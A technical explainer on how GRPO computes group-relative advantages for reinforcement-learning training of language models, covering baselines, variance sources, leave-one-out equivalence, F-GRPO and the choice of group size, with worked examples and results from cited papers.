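# Group-relative advantages in GRPO: what a per-prompt baseline removes, what it leaves to luck, and the proposed corrections

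## How GRPO scores a completion against its group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checking program or a second model scores each one. The algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. GRPO raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

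GRPO spread after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community has since "largely abandoned critics", the separately trained networks that earlier methods used to predict how well an answer would score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists two successors to GRPO, GSPO and CISPO, that keep the group-relative score but change other parts of the update. Z.ai, however, returned to a critic for its agent model GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

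The question is called a prompt, each answer is a completion, and the number a completion receives is its reward. In the simplest case, which is now very common, the reward is 1 for a correct completion and 0 for an incorrect one. GRPO compares completions of the same prompt with each other because a raw reward depends on both the quality of the completion and the luck of getting an easy or hard prompt. A correct answer to an easy problem is weak evidence of quality, because nearly any attempt would have succeeded.

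### The policy gradient

A language model assigns a probability to every possible completion y of a prompt x. Write this probability as π(y|x). It depends on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The success rate p of the current model on the prompt is the total probability of all the correct completions, or equally the average reward:

p = Σ π(y|x) · r(y), summed over every possible completion y

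Training should move the parameters in the direction that raises p, which is the gradient ∇p. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because the number of possible completions is astronomically large. A piece of calculus gets round this. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π · ∇ log π, and so

∇p = Σ π(y|x) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The right-hand side is an average over completions drawn from the model itself, and anyone can estimate an average from a sample. The resulting rule, known as the policy gradient, goes back to Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992:

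update ∝ r · ∇ log π(y|x)

Lambert reads the rule as a product. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes this completion more likely. The number multiplying it sets how far to move, and its sign determines whether the completion becomes more or less likely.

The rule is right on average but very noisy from one sample to the next. Suppose the grader added 10 to every reward, so that incorrect completions received 10 and correct ones 11. The best model would be the same as before, but every sampled completion would now get a large push upwards, and the effect of the small difference between 10 and 11 would emerge only after these shared pushes had cancelled out over a great many samples. Rewards of 0 and 1 cause a milder form of the same problem. An incorrect completion has no effect, and a correct one gets the full push whether the prompt was hard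 or trivial.

The remedy is to subtract a reference value, the baseline b, before multiplying. The difference r − b is the advantage. If the gradient of the log-probability has roughly the same length for every completion, the noise in the update grows with the average squared multiplier, and the saving is easy to work out. Take the success rate itself as the baseline. On a prompt with p = 0.25, the average squared multiplier falls from 0.25 to 0.19. On an easy prompt with p = 0.9, it falls from 0.9 to 0.09. (The saving depends on that assumption. Where incorrect completions have much longer gradients than correct ones, subtracting the average reward can even add noise.)

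### Why the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged

Subtracting something from every reward looks as if it should change what the model learns. It does not, provided that the baseline depends only on the prompt. The baseline's average contribution to the update is

Σ π(y|x) · b(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = b(x) · Σ ∇π(y|x) = b(x) · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the logarithm identity again and takes b(x) outside the sum. The last step holds because the probabilities of all completions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. A model cannot make every completion more likely at once, so giving them all the same weight produces an average gradient of zero. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, class this baseline term as a control variate, a quantity with a known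 average that is subtracted from an estimate to reduce its variance.

Everything hangs on taking b(x) outside the sum. A baseline that varied with the completion would have to stay inside, and the argument would fail. The success rate p passes the test even though it is itself an average over completions, since the averaging leaves a number that the prompt alone determines; the course note *ESE650 Note2 Var reduction* makes the same observation about averages of this kind in general. The average of a few sampled completions is a more delicate case, because the completion under evaluation is one of those that went into it. (A leave-one-out baseline, the average of the other completions only, avoids the overlap.)

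### PPO's critic and its cost

In practice nobody knows p, so a training method has to estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for most early training on human feedback, does this with a critic, a second network trained alongside the model. The critic uses the prompt and the completion so far to predict the reward to come. Its prediction changes as the text grows, so each token (a word or piece of a word) gets its own advantage. In Lambert's example, a completion earns a final reward of 0.73. The critic's prediction rises from 0.45 at the start to 0.73 at the end, so the advantage falls from 0.28 to zero.

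If the critic serves only as a baseline, its inaccuracy adds noise but doesn't change the expected update, because the proof above holds for any function of the text so far, however poorly it predicts. PPO usually also uses the critic for bootstrapping, which means replacing part of the actual outcome with the critic's own later predictions. This typically reduces the noise further but lets the critic's errors into the expected update. Wei and colleagues treat the extent of bootstrapping as a way to trade variance against bias.

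The critic also adds substantial memory and computation because, as Shao and colleagues point out, it is typically another model of comparable size to the one being trained. They add that with language models the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token. Lambert notes that research has not settled how best to build a value predictor out of a language model.

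### The group in place of the critic

GRPO drops the critic and estimates the baseline by brute repetition. For each prompt, the current model produces a group of G completions, with rewards r₁ to r_G. The average of these rewards is the group mean, and the advantage of completion i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the same group. Every token of completion i receives the same Aᵢ, so the method makes no attempt to tell a good step from a bad one within a completion. (*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores individual reasoning steps.) In the original experiment the group size was 64, the training set held about 144,000 mathematics questions, and a learned reward model supplied the rewards.

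When a correct completion earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, and k of the G completions in a group are correct, the group mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √((k/G)(1 − k/G)). For example, if two of eight completions of an algebra problem are correct, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Completion | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation |
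|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2 of 8) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Incorrect (6 of 8) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Under the raw rule, the six failures would have had no effect. With the group mean subtracted, each failure has an advantage a third the size of a success's and opposite in sign, so the eight advantages sum to zero. The same two correct answers would have had smaller advantages in a group with more successes. If six of the eight had been correct, the group mean would have been 0.75 and each success would have had an advantage of 0.25 before division.

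Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much one prompt counts relative to another, but not the balance between successes and failures inside a group. It multiplies every advantage in this group by 2.31, but would multiply those in a group with four correct completions out of eight by exactly 2. Some researchers regard this uneven weighting as a flaw, and the variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which gives the third column of the table. Shao and colleagues write only "std", without specifying whether to divide by G or G − 1 when computing it. Many statistics packages use G − 1, which would give a standard deviation of 0.463 for this group and advantages of 1.62 and −0.54.

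The full objective has other parts that don't affect how the advantage is calculated. Clipping, taken from PPO, stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction. A KL penalty discourages large departures from the distribution of a frozen reference copy of the model, although Lambert notes that many reasoning projects now switch it off. The original version also averages over the tokens of each completion, which makes the push per token weaker in long completions than in short ones. Without these parts, the update for one prompt is the average over the group of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ|x).

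### Three sources of luck in a reward

Chance can contribute to a reward of 1 in three ways. The training run may have drawn an easy prompt, on which most completions succeed (prompt-level luck). The model samples its text at random, so it may have produced a good completion where another attempt would have failed (sampling noise). Finally, after the completion is finished, a grader may misjudge it, or the reward may depend on an event that the completion does not determine, as when a model forecasts whether it will rain.

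Rewards vary because of the prompt, the correctness of the completion, and the grader's errors. Suppose half the prompts in a training set have a success rate of 0.25 and half have a success rate of 0.75, and the grader reverses its verdict one time in ten. Half of all rewards are then 1 and the rest are 0, so the variance of the reward is 0.25. The average reward is 0.3 on the harder prompts and 0.7 on the easier ones, so the prompt accounts for 0.04 of that 0.25. Whether the completion was correct accounts for 0.12, and the grader's errors account for the remaining 0.09. With a perfect grader, the prompt would account for 0.0625 and the completion for 0.1875.

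Tucker and colleagues similarly split the variance of the gradient estimate used for the update, in the more general setting of an agent that takes actions in different states. Their three parts are the variance due to the states visited, the action sampled in each state, and everything that happens afterwards. For a language model, one can treat the prompt as the state and the whole completion as the action.

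In their decomposition, a baseline reduces only the part due to the action and leaves the part due to the state unchanged. A baseline can still deal with the luck of the prompt, because a prompt's average reward multiplies the gradient of whichever completion the model happened to sample. The resulting noise varies with the completion, so it appears in the action term. The state term reflects real differences between prompts, each of which would move the model in its own direction even if one could average over all its completions. Only using more prompts in each step reduces this term.

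The size of each part depends on the task. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, Tucker and colleagues found that what happened after an action contributed far more noise than the choice of action, once they had subtracted a good state-dependent baseline and scored actions by their full discounted return. By contrast, in a mathematics problem with an exact answer checker, the completion fixes the reward, so the third source adds no noise.

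In the group of eight, the advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 depend only on how many completions were graded correct, which here is two. GRPO computes the same advantages whether the model's success rate on the prompt is 0.25, the prompt is much harder and the model got lucky twice, or the grader passed one wrong answer.

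## What the group mean removes and what it leaves

Subtracting the group mean cancels any amount that every completion of a prompt receives. If a grader adds c to all G rewards, the group mean also rises by c:

(rᵢ + c) − (mean + c) = rᵢ − mean

The standard deviation stays the same too, because it depends only on the differences between rewards. In the group of eight with two correct completions, a grader that awarded 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0 would still produce advantages of 1.73 and −0.58.

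The difficulty of the prompt drops out in the same way. Write each reward as the success rate plus a deviation, rᵢ = p + dᵢ, where the deviation is 1 − p for a correct completion and −p for an incorrect one. The group mean is then p plus the average deviation, so

rᵢ − mean = dᵢ − average of d₁, …, d_G

GRPO thus subtracts p exactly, even though p is unknown. But every advantage now includes the group's average deviation, which depends on the completions the model happened to produce.

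The cancellation requires that all completions in the group answer the same prompt. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on sets of photographs that differ in one small object. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote, and the question asks what she is holding. A model that always answers "smartphone" is right on one version and wrong on the other two. If each version has its own group, all the advantages are zero. If the three versions share a group, the mean reward is 1/3 and "smartphone" earns an advantage of 1.41 on the version where it is right, which is prompt-level luck again. The trained model got every version right in 52.6% of test sets with shared groups and 59.3% with separate groups.

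### The variance between prompts and within them

The variance of a right-or-wrong reward over a whole training set splits exactly into two parts:

Var(r) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

Var(p) is the variance between prompts, which measures how much their success rates differ. The average of p(1 − p) is the variance within prompts, since a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p).

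If two equally likely prompts have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, half of all rewards are 1, so the total variance is 0.25. The success rates lie 0.4 above and below their average of 0.5, so the variance between prompts is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within each prompt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A baseline equal to each prompt's success rate p removes the 0.16 and leaves the 0.09.

The share that a baseline can remove depends on how widely difficulty varies. It is 64% here, but only 25% for prompts with success rates of 0.25 and 0.75, and nothing at all if every prompt has the same success rate. *The Trace Is the State*, a 2026 paper that applies the same kind of comparison to teams of language-model agents, describes variation between groups as the dominant source of variance when training covers many different tasks. (*The Trace Is the State* derives the cancellation for groups that share a history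 of earlier steps, rather than only a prompt.)

Removing all the variance within prompts would also remove the difference between right and wrong answers, which the model learns from. *RAGEN-2* (2026) notes that a large spread of rewards on one prompt may come from real differences between completions or from noise in the evaluation.

The noise from prompts that push the model in different directions also remains, and Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, work out how it depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a training step uses B completions in total, with m completions for each prompt. For a given baseline, the covariance of the update is

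(within-prompt covariance)/B + m × (between-prompt covariance)/B

With 1,024 completions, a step can cover 1,024 prompts once each or 128 prompts eight times each. The second term is eight times larger with 128 prompts. Choi and colleagues tested this prediction on a 7-billion-parameter model by comparing one completion per prompt with eight, keeping the total number of completions the same. They computed the baselines from eight separate completions in both cases, so that only the number of prompts differed. Eight completions per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient, and the gap was wider on a mixture of domains than on mathematics alone.

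GRPO needs several completions per prompt to compute a baseline. A larger group gives a more accurate baseline but leaves room for fewer prompts. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives an optimal group size from this trade-off.

### How noisy the group mean is

The group mean estimates the success rate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G). For p = 0.25 and G = 8, this is 0.153, more than half of p itself. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. The original GRPO experiment used 64 completions per prompt, which would give an error of 0.054 for the same p.

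How serious this error is depends on the alternative. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) compares the group mean with a single average over the whole batch, which is less noisy but ignores differences between prompts. For the prompts with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a group mean of eight rewards has an average squared error of 0.09/8, about 0.011, while a batch average of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.16. The batch average would have the smaller error only if the success rates were much closer together.

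The error in the baseline passes into the advantages. The calculation is simplest for the leave-one-out baseline, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, use to train language models on human preferences in a method called RLOO. The average of the other G − 1 rewards is an unbiased estimate of p and is independent of the completion under evaluation, so the two variances add:

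p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/(G − 1) = p(1 − p) · G/(G − 1)

If p were known exactly, the variance of the advantage would be p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at p = 0.25. The leave-one-out baseline raises this to 0.190 with 64 completions, 0.214 with eight and 0.375 with two. GRPO's baseline includes the completion being evaluated, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this only rescales the advantages by a constant factor, before any division by the standard deviation. The learning rate can absorb this factor.

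An estimated baseline can therefore add more noise to the update than it removes. With no baseline, the average squared multiplier in the update is p. The leave-one-out baseline gives a smaller value only when p is greater than 1/G, which is 0.125 for eight completions. (As before, this assumes gradients of similar length.) On the prompt with p = 0.9, the leave-one-out baseline cuts the average squared multiplier from 0.9 to 0.103. On the prompt with p = 0.1, it raises it slightly, from 0.1 to 0.103. Nearly all of the benefit comes from easy prompts, where raw rewards would strongly reinforce almost every completion.

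### One correct answer, several possible advantages

For example, when p = 0.25 and G = 8, a correct completion's advantage depends on how many of the other seven completions are also correct. That number adds noise because it has nothing to do with the completion's own quality.

| Correct completions in the group (k) | Share of all groups | Probability, given that this completion is correct | Reward minus group mean | Normalised advantage |
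|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 31.1% | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 20.8% | 31.1% | 0.625 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 8.7% | 17.3% | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The remaining groups have either no correct completion (10.0% of all groups) or five or more (2.7%). A correct completion has a 7.1% chance of being in a group with five or more successes, where its normalised advantage is at most 0.77. The two probability columns differ because the completion's own success counts towards k.

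If the success rate were known, every correct completion of this prompt would have a normalised advantage of 1.73. With an estimated baseline, the same completion receives 2.65 if the other seven all fail and 1.00 if three of them succeed. Dividing by the standard deviation increases the ratio of the largest advantage in the table to the smallest from 1.75 to 2.65. Luck also affects incorrect completions, whose normalised advantage is −0.38 in a group with one success and −1.00 in a group with four.

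### How sampling noise can steer a training run

These errors would average out over many groups sampled from a fixed model. But training updates the model after every step, and the updated model generates the completions for the next one. An early chance error can therefore change the later data that might have corrected it.

Whether later updates correct an accidental change depends on the reward. If the accident lowers the success rate, the expected update still points towards a higher rate, so later updates tend to undo the damage. But if it shifts probability from one correct method to another, the success rate stays the same and later updates have no tendency to reverse the shift. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows formally that a model that always gives the same correct answer earns the same expected reward as one that spreads its probability evenly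 over all the correct answers.

Such accidents happen more often than not. If two correct methods are equally likely and a group contains four correct completions, the methods split evenly only three times in eight. Otherwise one method receives more upward pushes, becomes more probable and supplies more of the next group. Lochab and colleagues analyse a simple softmax model, in which each answer has a score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. They show that the expected gap between the scores of two correct answers widens at a rate proportional to the difference in their probabilities. They compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour adds another ball of that colour. In a small simulation with three correct answers, all equally likely at the start, GRPO concentrated on one of them, and early sampling luck determined which.

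*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) first analyses GRPO with infinitely large groups, which removes sampling noise. The correct method with the highest initial probability still takes over, because the expected update favours methods that are already common. Finite groups add random fluctuations around this path, which Rad and colleagues liken to genetic drift in a small population. The fluctuations are proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G. They matter most when two methods start out nearly equal, since a small fluctuation can then decide which one the expected update goes on to favour. Both analyses give each method its own adjustable score, whereas a language model shares its parameters across all methods and prompts, so the speed of the process in practice has to be measured.

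Older work had shown that a baseline can change the outcome of training without changing the expected update. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that chooses among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and starts with less than a 1% chance of choosing the best one. The variance of the gradient estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value produce the same variance. Chung and colleagues ran 15 trajectories with each. Every run with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower one settled permanently on the action worth 0.7.

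The difference comes from the sign of the advantages. A low baseline makes most of them positive, so the algorithm reinforces whatever it samples and then samples it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. In a problem with two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, they fixed the baseline at −1, so that even the action with reward 0 had a positive advantage. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs got stuck on that action.

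These results apply only partly to GRPO. Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, which in effect divides each push by the probability of the sampled action, so rare actions have a large influence. They prove a convergence result for the ordinary gradient in the two-action problem. With rewards of 0 and 1, the group mean is never negative, so GRPO never reinforces an incorrect completion. But it can reinforce a completion worth 0.7 in a group with a low average, as in the three-action problem. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, finds that the variance of the natural gradient is unbounded with or without a baseline. It concludes that subtracting the expected reward helps in that setting by making updates less aggressive. In GRPO, a correct completion gets the most aggressive push when all the others in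 its group fail, which at p = 0.25 is partly a matter of chance.

### Correct solutions that the group missed: F-GRPO

A finite group also affects the correct solutions that it does not contain. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often GRPO updates the model on a prompt without having sampled a particular rare kind of correct solution. If that kind of solution has probability τ, the probability of such an update is

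(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that no completion is of the rare kind. The other two terms subtract the chance that the completions are all correct or all incorrect, because such groups have zero advantages and cause no update.

Suppose p = 0.25 and one correct completion in ten is of the rare kind, so τ = 0.025. The probability that a group produces an update but contains no rare solution is 34% with two completions per group, 72% with eight, 44% with 32 and 20% with 64. Very small groups often produce no update because all their completions get the same reward, and very large groups usually include the rare solution. Eight completions, a common choice, is close to the worst case in this example.

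The effect on the missing solution then depends on the prompt's difficulty, as a softmax model with three outcomes shows. Suppose that on an easy prompt a common correct method has probability 0.675, a rare correct method 0.075 and a wrong answer 0.25. Six of eight completions are correct, all using the common method. Suppose also that each completion changes the score of its outcome by a tenth of its normalised advantage. The common method's score then rises by 0.35, the wrong answer's falls by 0.35, and the rare method's does not change. The success rate rises from 0.75 to 0.85, but the rare method's probability falls from 0.075 to 0.062 because the common method gains more probability than the wrong answer loses.

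The result reverses on a hard prompt. Suppose the common method has probability 0.225, the rare method 0.025 and a wrong answer 0.75, and two of eight completions are correct, both by the common method. The scores change by the same amounts as before, but the probability of the rare method rises from 0.025 to 0.029, because the wrong answers lose more probability than the common method gains. Lochab and colleagues describe the loss of unsampled solutions as a general effect of probabilities having to sum to 1. Plyusov and colleagues' formula contains both opposing effects, which fits the example better.

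F-GRPO accordingly weakens updates on easy prompts. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − k/G)^γ

where γ is a setting that controls the strength of the correction. With γ = 0.5 and eight completions, the factor is 0.94 for a group with one success, 0.71 for four and 0.35 for seven. Since nobody can observe which solutions are missing, Plyusov and colleagues use the number correct as a stand-in for how much of the correct behaviour the group has already covered. The factor is therefore itself subject to sampling noise: a hard prompt that happens to yield four successes gets a smaller factor than the same prompt with one.

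Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@1 and pass@256 on six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@256 is the probability that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. Pass@256 falls when a model stops producing the rarer solutions that some problems require.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
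| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, G = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, G = 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| F-GRPO, G = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

At a group size of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1 under ordinary GRPO to 70.3. Ordinary GRPO had scored below the base model, so the correction mostly restores performance lost in training. F-GRPO also matched the pass@256 of GRPO with 32 completions while using a quarter as many, although its pass@1 was slightly lower. The dip at intermediate group sizes agrees with the formula for missed solutions.

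The factor improved pass@256 on mathematics by 0.3 to 8.1 points in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods (GRPO and its variants DAPO and CISPO). The improvement in pass@1 was less consistent. On Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared only with γ = 0.5. With γ = 1 and 2, pass@1 fell to 37.2 and 36.1, just below ordinary GRPO, though pass@256 stayed above 70.

A large part of the mathematics result may come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction from the factor, this alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points. On benchmarks outside mathematics, the lower learning rate raised pass@256 only from 55.9 to 57.9, but F-GRPO reached 63.3. Another method, DS-GRPO, which changes the rewards of individual completions, beat F-GRPO on pass@256 on both sets of benchmarks (73.8 and 68.3) but had lower pass@1.

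A set of 1,263 correct solutions that the base model rarely produced provides more direct evidence on missing solutions. Training with groups of eight made these solutions less probable than training with groups of two or 32 did, and F-GRPO reduced this loss of probability. But vanishing alternatives within a prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because pass@256 also dropped early in training when Plyusov and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model on mazes with exactly one accepted path each. On these mazes, F-GRPO with groups of eight and γ = 0.5 raised the final pass@256 from 73.4 to 84.0.

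## The view that the group mean is a sound baseline

A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only if it does not depend on the completion being scored. GRPO's group mean does depend on it, because the mean includes that completion's own reward. In a group of eight, a correct answer raises the mean by 0.125 and lowers its own advantage by the same amount. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, compares this to grading students on a curve that includes their own score. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it self-inclusion.

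Defenders of the group mean accept that including a response's own reward in its baseline biases the update. They argue that, with ordinary rewards and before any division by the standard deviation, this bias changes only the update's size.

### Self-inclusion as a change of scale

Write sᵢ for ∇ log π(yᵢ|x), the direction that makes completion i more likely. The expected contribution of completion i to the update is

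E[(rᵢ − mean) · sᵢ] = E[rᵢ · sᵢ] − (1/G) · Σ E[rⱼ · sᵢ], summed over all j from 1 to G

The first term on the right is the true gradient ∇p. In the sum, the reward of any other completion is independent of sᵢ, and sᵢ averages to zero, so G − 1 of the terms vanish. Only the completion's own reward correlates with sᵢ, and that term equals ∇p again. The result is

expected update = ∇p − ∇p/G = (G − 1)/G · ∇p

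*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the same factor, which is 0.5 for groups of two, 0.875 for groups of eight and 0.984 for groups of 64.

The same factor links the two baselines in every single group, not just on average. Let bᵢ be the leave-one-out baseline, the average of the other G − 1 rewards. The rewards of the whole group then add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ. Dividing by G gives the group mean, and subtracting this from rᵢ gives

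rᵢ − mean = (G − 1)/G · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

Bay and Yearick (2026) give a short proof in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. In the group of eight with two correct completions, a correct completion has one success among the other seven, so its leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. An incorrect completion has two, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. Multiplying both by 7/8 gives 0.75 and −0.25, exactly the values GRPO gets by subtracting the group mean.

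With groups of eight, then, subtracting the group mean is the same as using the leave-one-out baseline with a learning rate one eighth lower. *Le Critique* (2026) calls the bias "not too problematic" for this reason. *What Broke & Why* predicts that switching to the leave-one-out baseline will make training "slightly cleaner, not different in kind."

A run with a KL penalty needs one more adjustment, because the factor shrinks the part of the update that comes from rewards but not the penalty. This makes the penalty relatively stronger, by a factor of 8/7 for groups of eight and 2 for groups of two.

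### From leave-one-out to RLOO

The leave-one-out baseline is older than GRPO. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) used it in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* to train a model on the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of places, here 20. The model sampled several tours for each map, and each tour's baseline came from the others. This reached the same performance with less data than methods that sample one tour per map and take the baseline from the rest of the batch or from the model's greedy tour. It also saved computation, because the model had to encode each map only once. The slides for a follow-up, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), credit the baseline to Mnih and Rezende (2016).

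Ahmadian and colleagues brought the method to language models as RLOO, treating a whole completion as a single action. In their experiments on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue, RLOO beat PPO, as well as DPO and RAFT, which avoid reinforcement learning, with every model and dataset they tried. They also found that reward fell as PPO relied more on its critic's predictions and less on actual outcomes, which adds bias but lowers variance. This result is not evidence against the group mean, because a critic's errors can point the update in a wrong direction and the factor (G − 1)/G cannot.

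Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, is therefore RLOO with a different learning rate. An appendix to the Dr. GRPO paper makes this point. Bay and Yearick conclude that dividing by the standard deviation is the only step in GRPO's advantage calculation that changes what the model is trained to maximise.

### Comparison with an oracle

An unbiased update can still be too noisy to be useful. Zhou and colleagues make the best theoretical case for the group mean. They compare it with an oracle, a hypothetical algorithm that has access to each prompt's exact success rate p and subtracts p instead.

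They start by rewriting the leave-one-out update as an average over all pairs of completions in the group:

average over pairs of ½ · (rᵢ − rⱼ) · (sᵢ − sⱼ)

Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. The sample variance is another example, since it equals half the squared difference between two observations, averaged over all pairs. A pair of completions with the same reward contributes nothing. A mixed pair, with one correct and one incorrect completion, pushes the model towards the correct one and away from the incorrect one. The group of eight with two correct completions has 28 pairs, of which 12 are mixed. This formula has no baseline, and each pair gives ∇p on average because its two completions are independent.

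A standard result on U-statistics, the Hoeffding decomposition, then splits the update into three uncorrelated parts. The first is the true gradient. The second is the sampling noise that would affect the oracle too, and the third is the extra noise from having to estimate p. For one prompt, the mean squared error is

(oracle's noise)/G + a term of order 1/G²

Doubling the group halves the first term but roughly quarters the second, so the cost of not knowing p soon becomes negligible.

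Zhou and colleagues also prove that, as groups grow, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller error. They assume that the squared length of sᵢ is uncorrelated with the reward on any given prompt. This excludes the case, mentioned earlier, where incorrect completions have much longer gradients than correct ones.

To test the comparison, Zhou and colleagues measured gradient errors on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in three versions of increasing ability and tried group sizes from 4 to 64. Raw rewards without a baseline gave the largest error in every case. The leave-one-out baseline came close to the oracle with eight completions and was nearly indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64. (The oracle's advantage is a fair yardstick here because all three methods used the same completions per prompt and the same number of prompts.)

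The theory extends from single updates to the trained model, but under stronger assumptions. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap between the final model and the best possible one asymptotically has the same distribution as the oracle's gap. Their proof assumes that the gradient can be small only when the model is close to the best achievable reward. Some of Chung and colleagues' runs violate this assumption because they settled permanently on an inferior answer.

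The main theorems cover a simplified GRPO that uses the leave-one-out baseline, omits the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty, and makes one update per batch. Dr. GRPO is close to this version. An appendix treats the standard algorithm, where the results are weaker:

| | Simplified GRPO | Standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise formula | Exact for every group of two or more | Holds only in the limit of large groups |
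| Error of the update | Oracle's error plus a term of order 1/G² | An upper bound, with added bias from making several updates per batch |
| What training maximises | Average success rate | A transformed success rate, less any KL penalty |

The results for standard GRPO also require the spread of rewards on a prompt to stay above some positive minimum. This condition fails on prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. Neither version averages over the tokens of each completion, as the original algorithm does.

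### The best group size

Gong and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Zhou's, put the trade-off between larger groups and more prompts into an exact formula. With B prompts and G completions each, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out update is

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradients of different prompts disagree, c₂ measures the sampling noise that remains even when p is known, and c₃ measures the cost of estimating p. Let N = BG be the fixed total. The three terms become c₁G/N, c₂/N and c₃/(N(G − 1)). The first grows with the group size, the second stays the same and the third shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

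G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

If c₃ is 49 times c₁, for example, the best group size is eight. This size doesn't depend on the total N, so a larger budget should go entirely into more prompts. Zhou and colleagues had earlier derived a best size of √(c₃/c₁) from a slightly looser formula.

Their training experiments support this only weakly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,024 completions per step and group sizes from 4 to 128, with five runs per group size. Groups of 32 gave the highest accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model did best with groups of 64 at budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 completions, and with groups of 128 at 4,096, but each result came from a single run. At the smallest budget, accuracy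 was 76.8% with groups of four, 74.9% with eight and 77.5% with 16, which looks more like chance than a smooth curve with one peak.

Zhou and colleagues call the optimal group size universal, meaning it does not change with the budget or the number of training steps. But their theory defines c₁ and c₃ as worst cases over all possible models, so neither can change during training. Gong and colleagues measured the error at several checkpoints on GSM8K and three synthetic tasks, and found that the best size shifted as the model learned. Their method re-estimates c₃/c₁ from a pilot sample, at first after 25 steps and later every 50. A plain estimate becomes unstable when c₁ is close to zero, so the method penalises group sizes whose predicted error is uncertain. Models trained this way consistently outperformed models trained with a fixed group size, though training took modestly longer.

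### Where the factor stops being harmless

Adjusting the learning rate can cancel the factor (G − 1)/G only if every prompt has the same group size. If one prompt has 16 completions and another has two, the group mean multiplies the first gradient by 0.94 and the second by 0.5. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem while training a model to write GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors. The model revised each kernel over several turns, and some attempts ended early or ran out of context. Later turns therefore had fewer attempts to compare, and the group mean shrank their updates more. Liu and colleagues removed this discrepancy by switching to a leave-one-out baseline for each turn.

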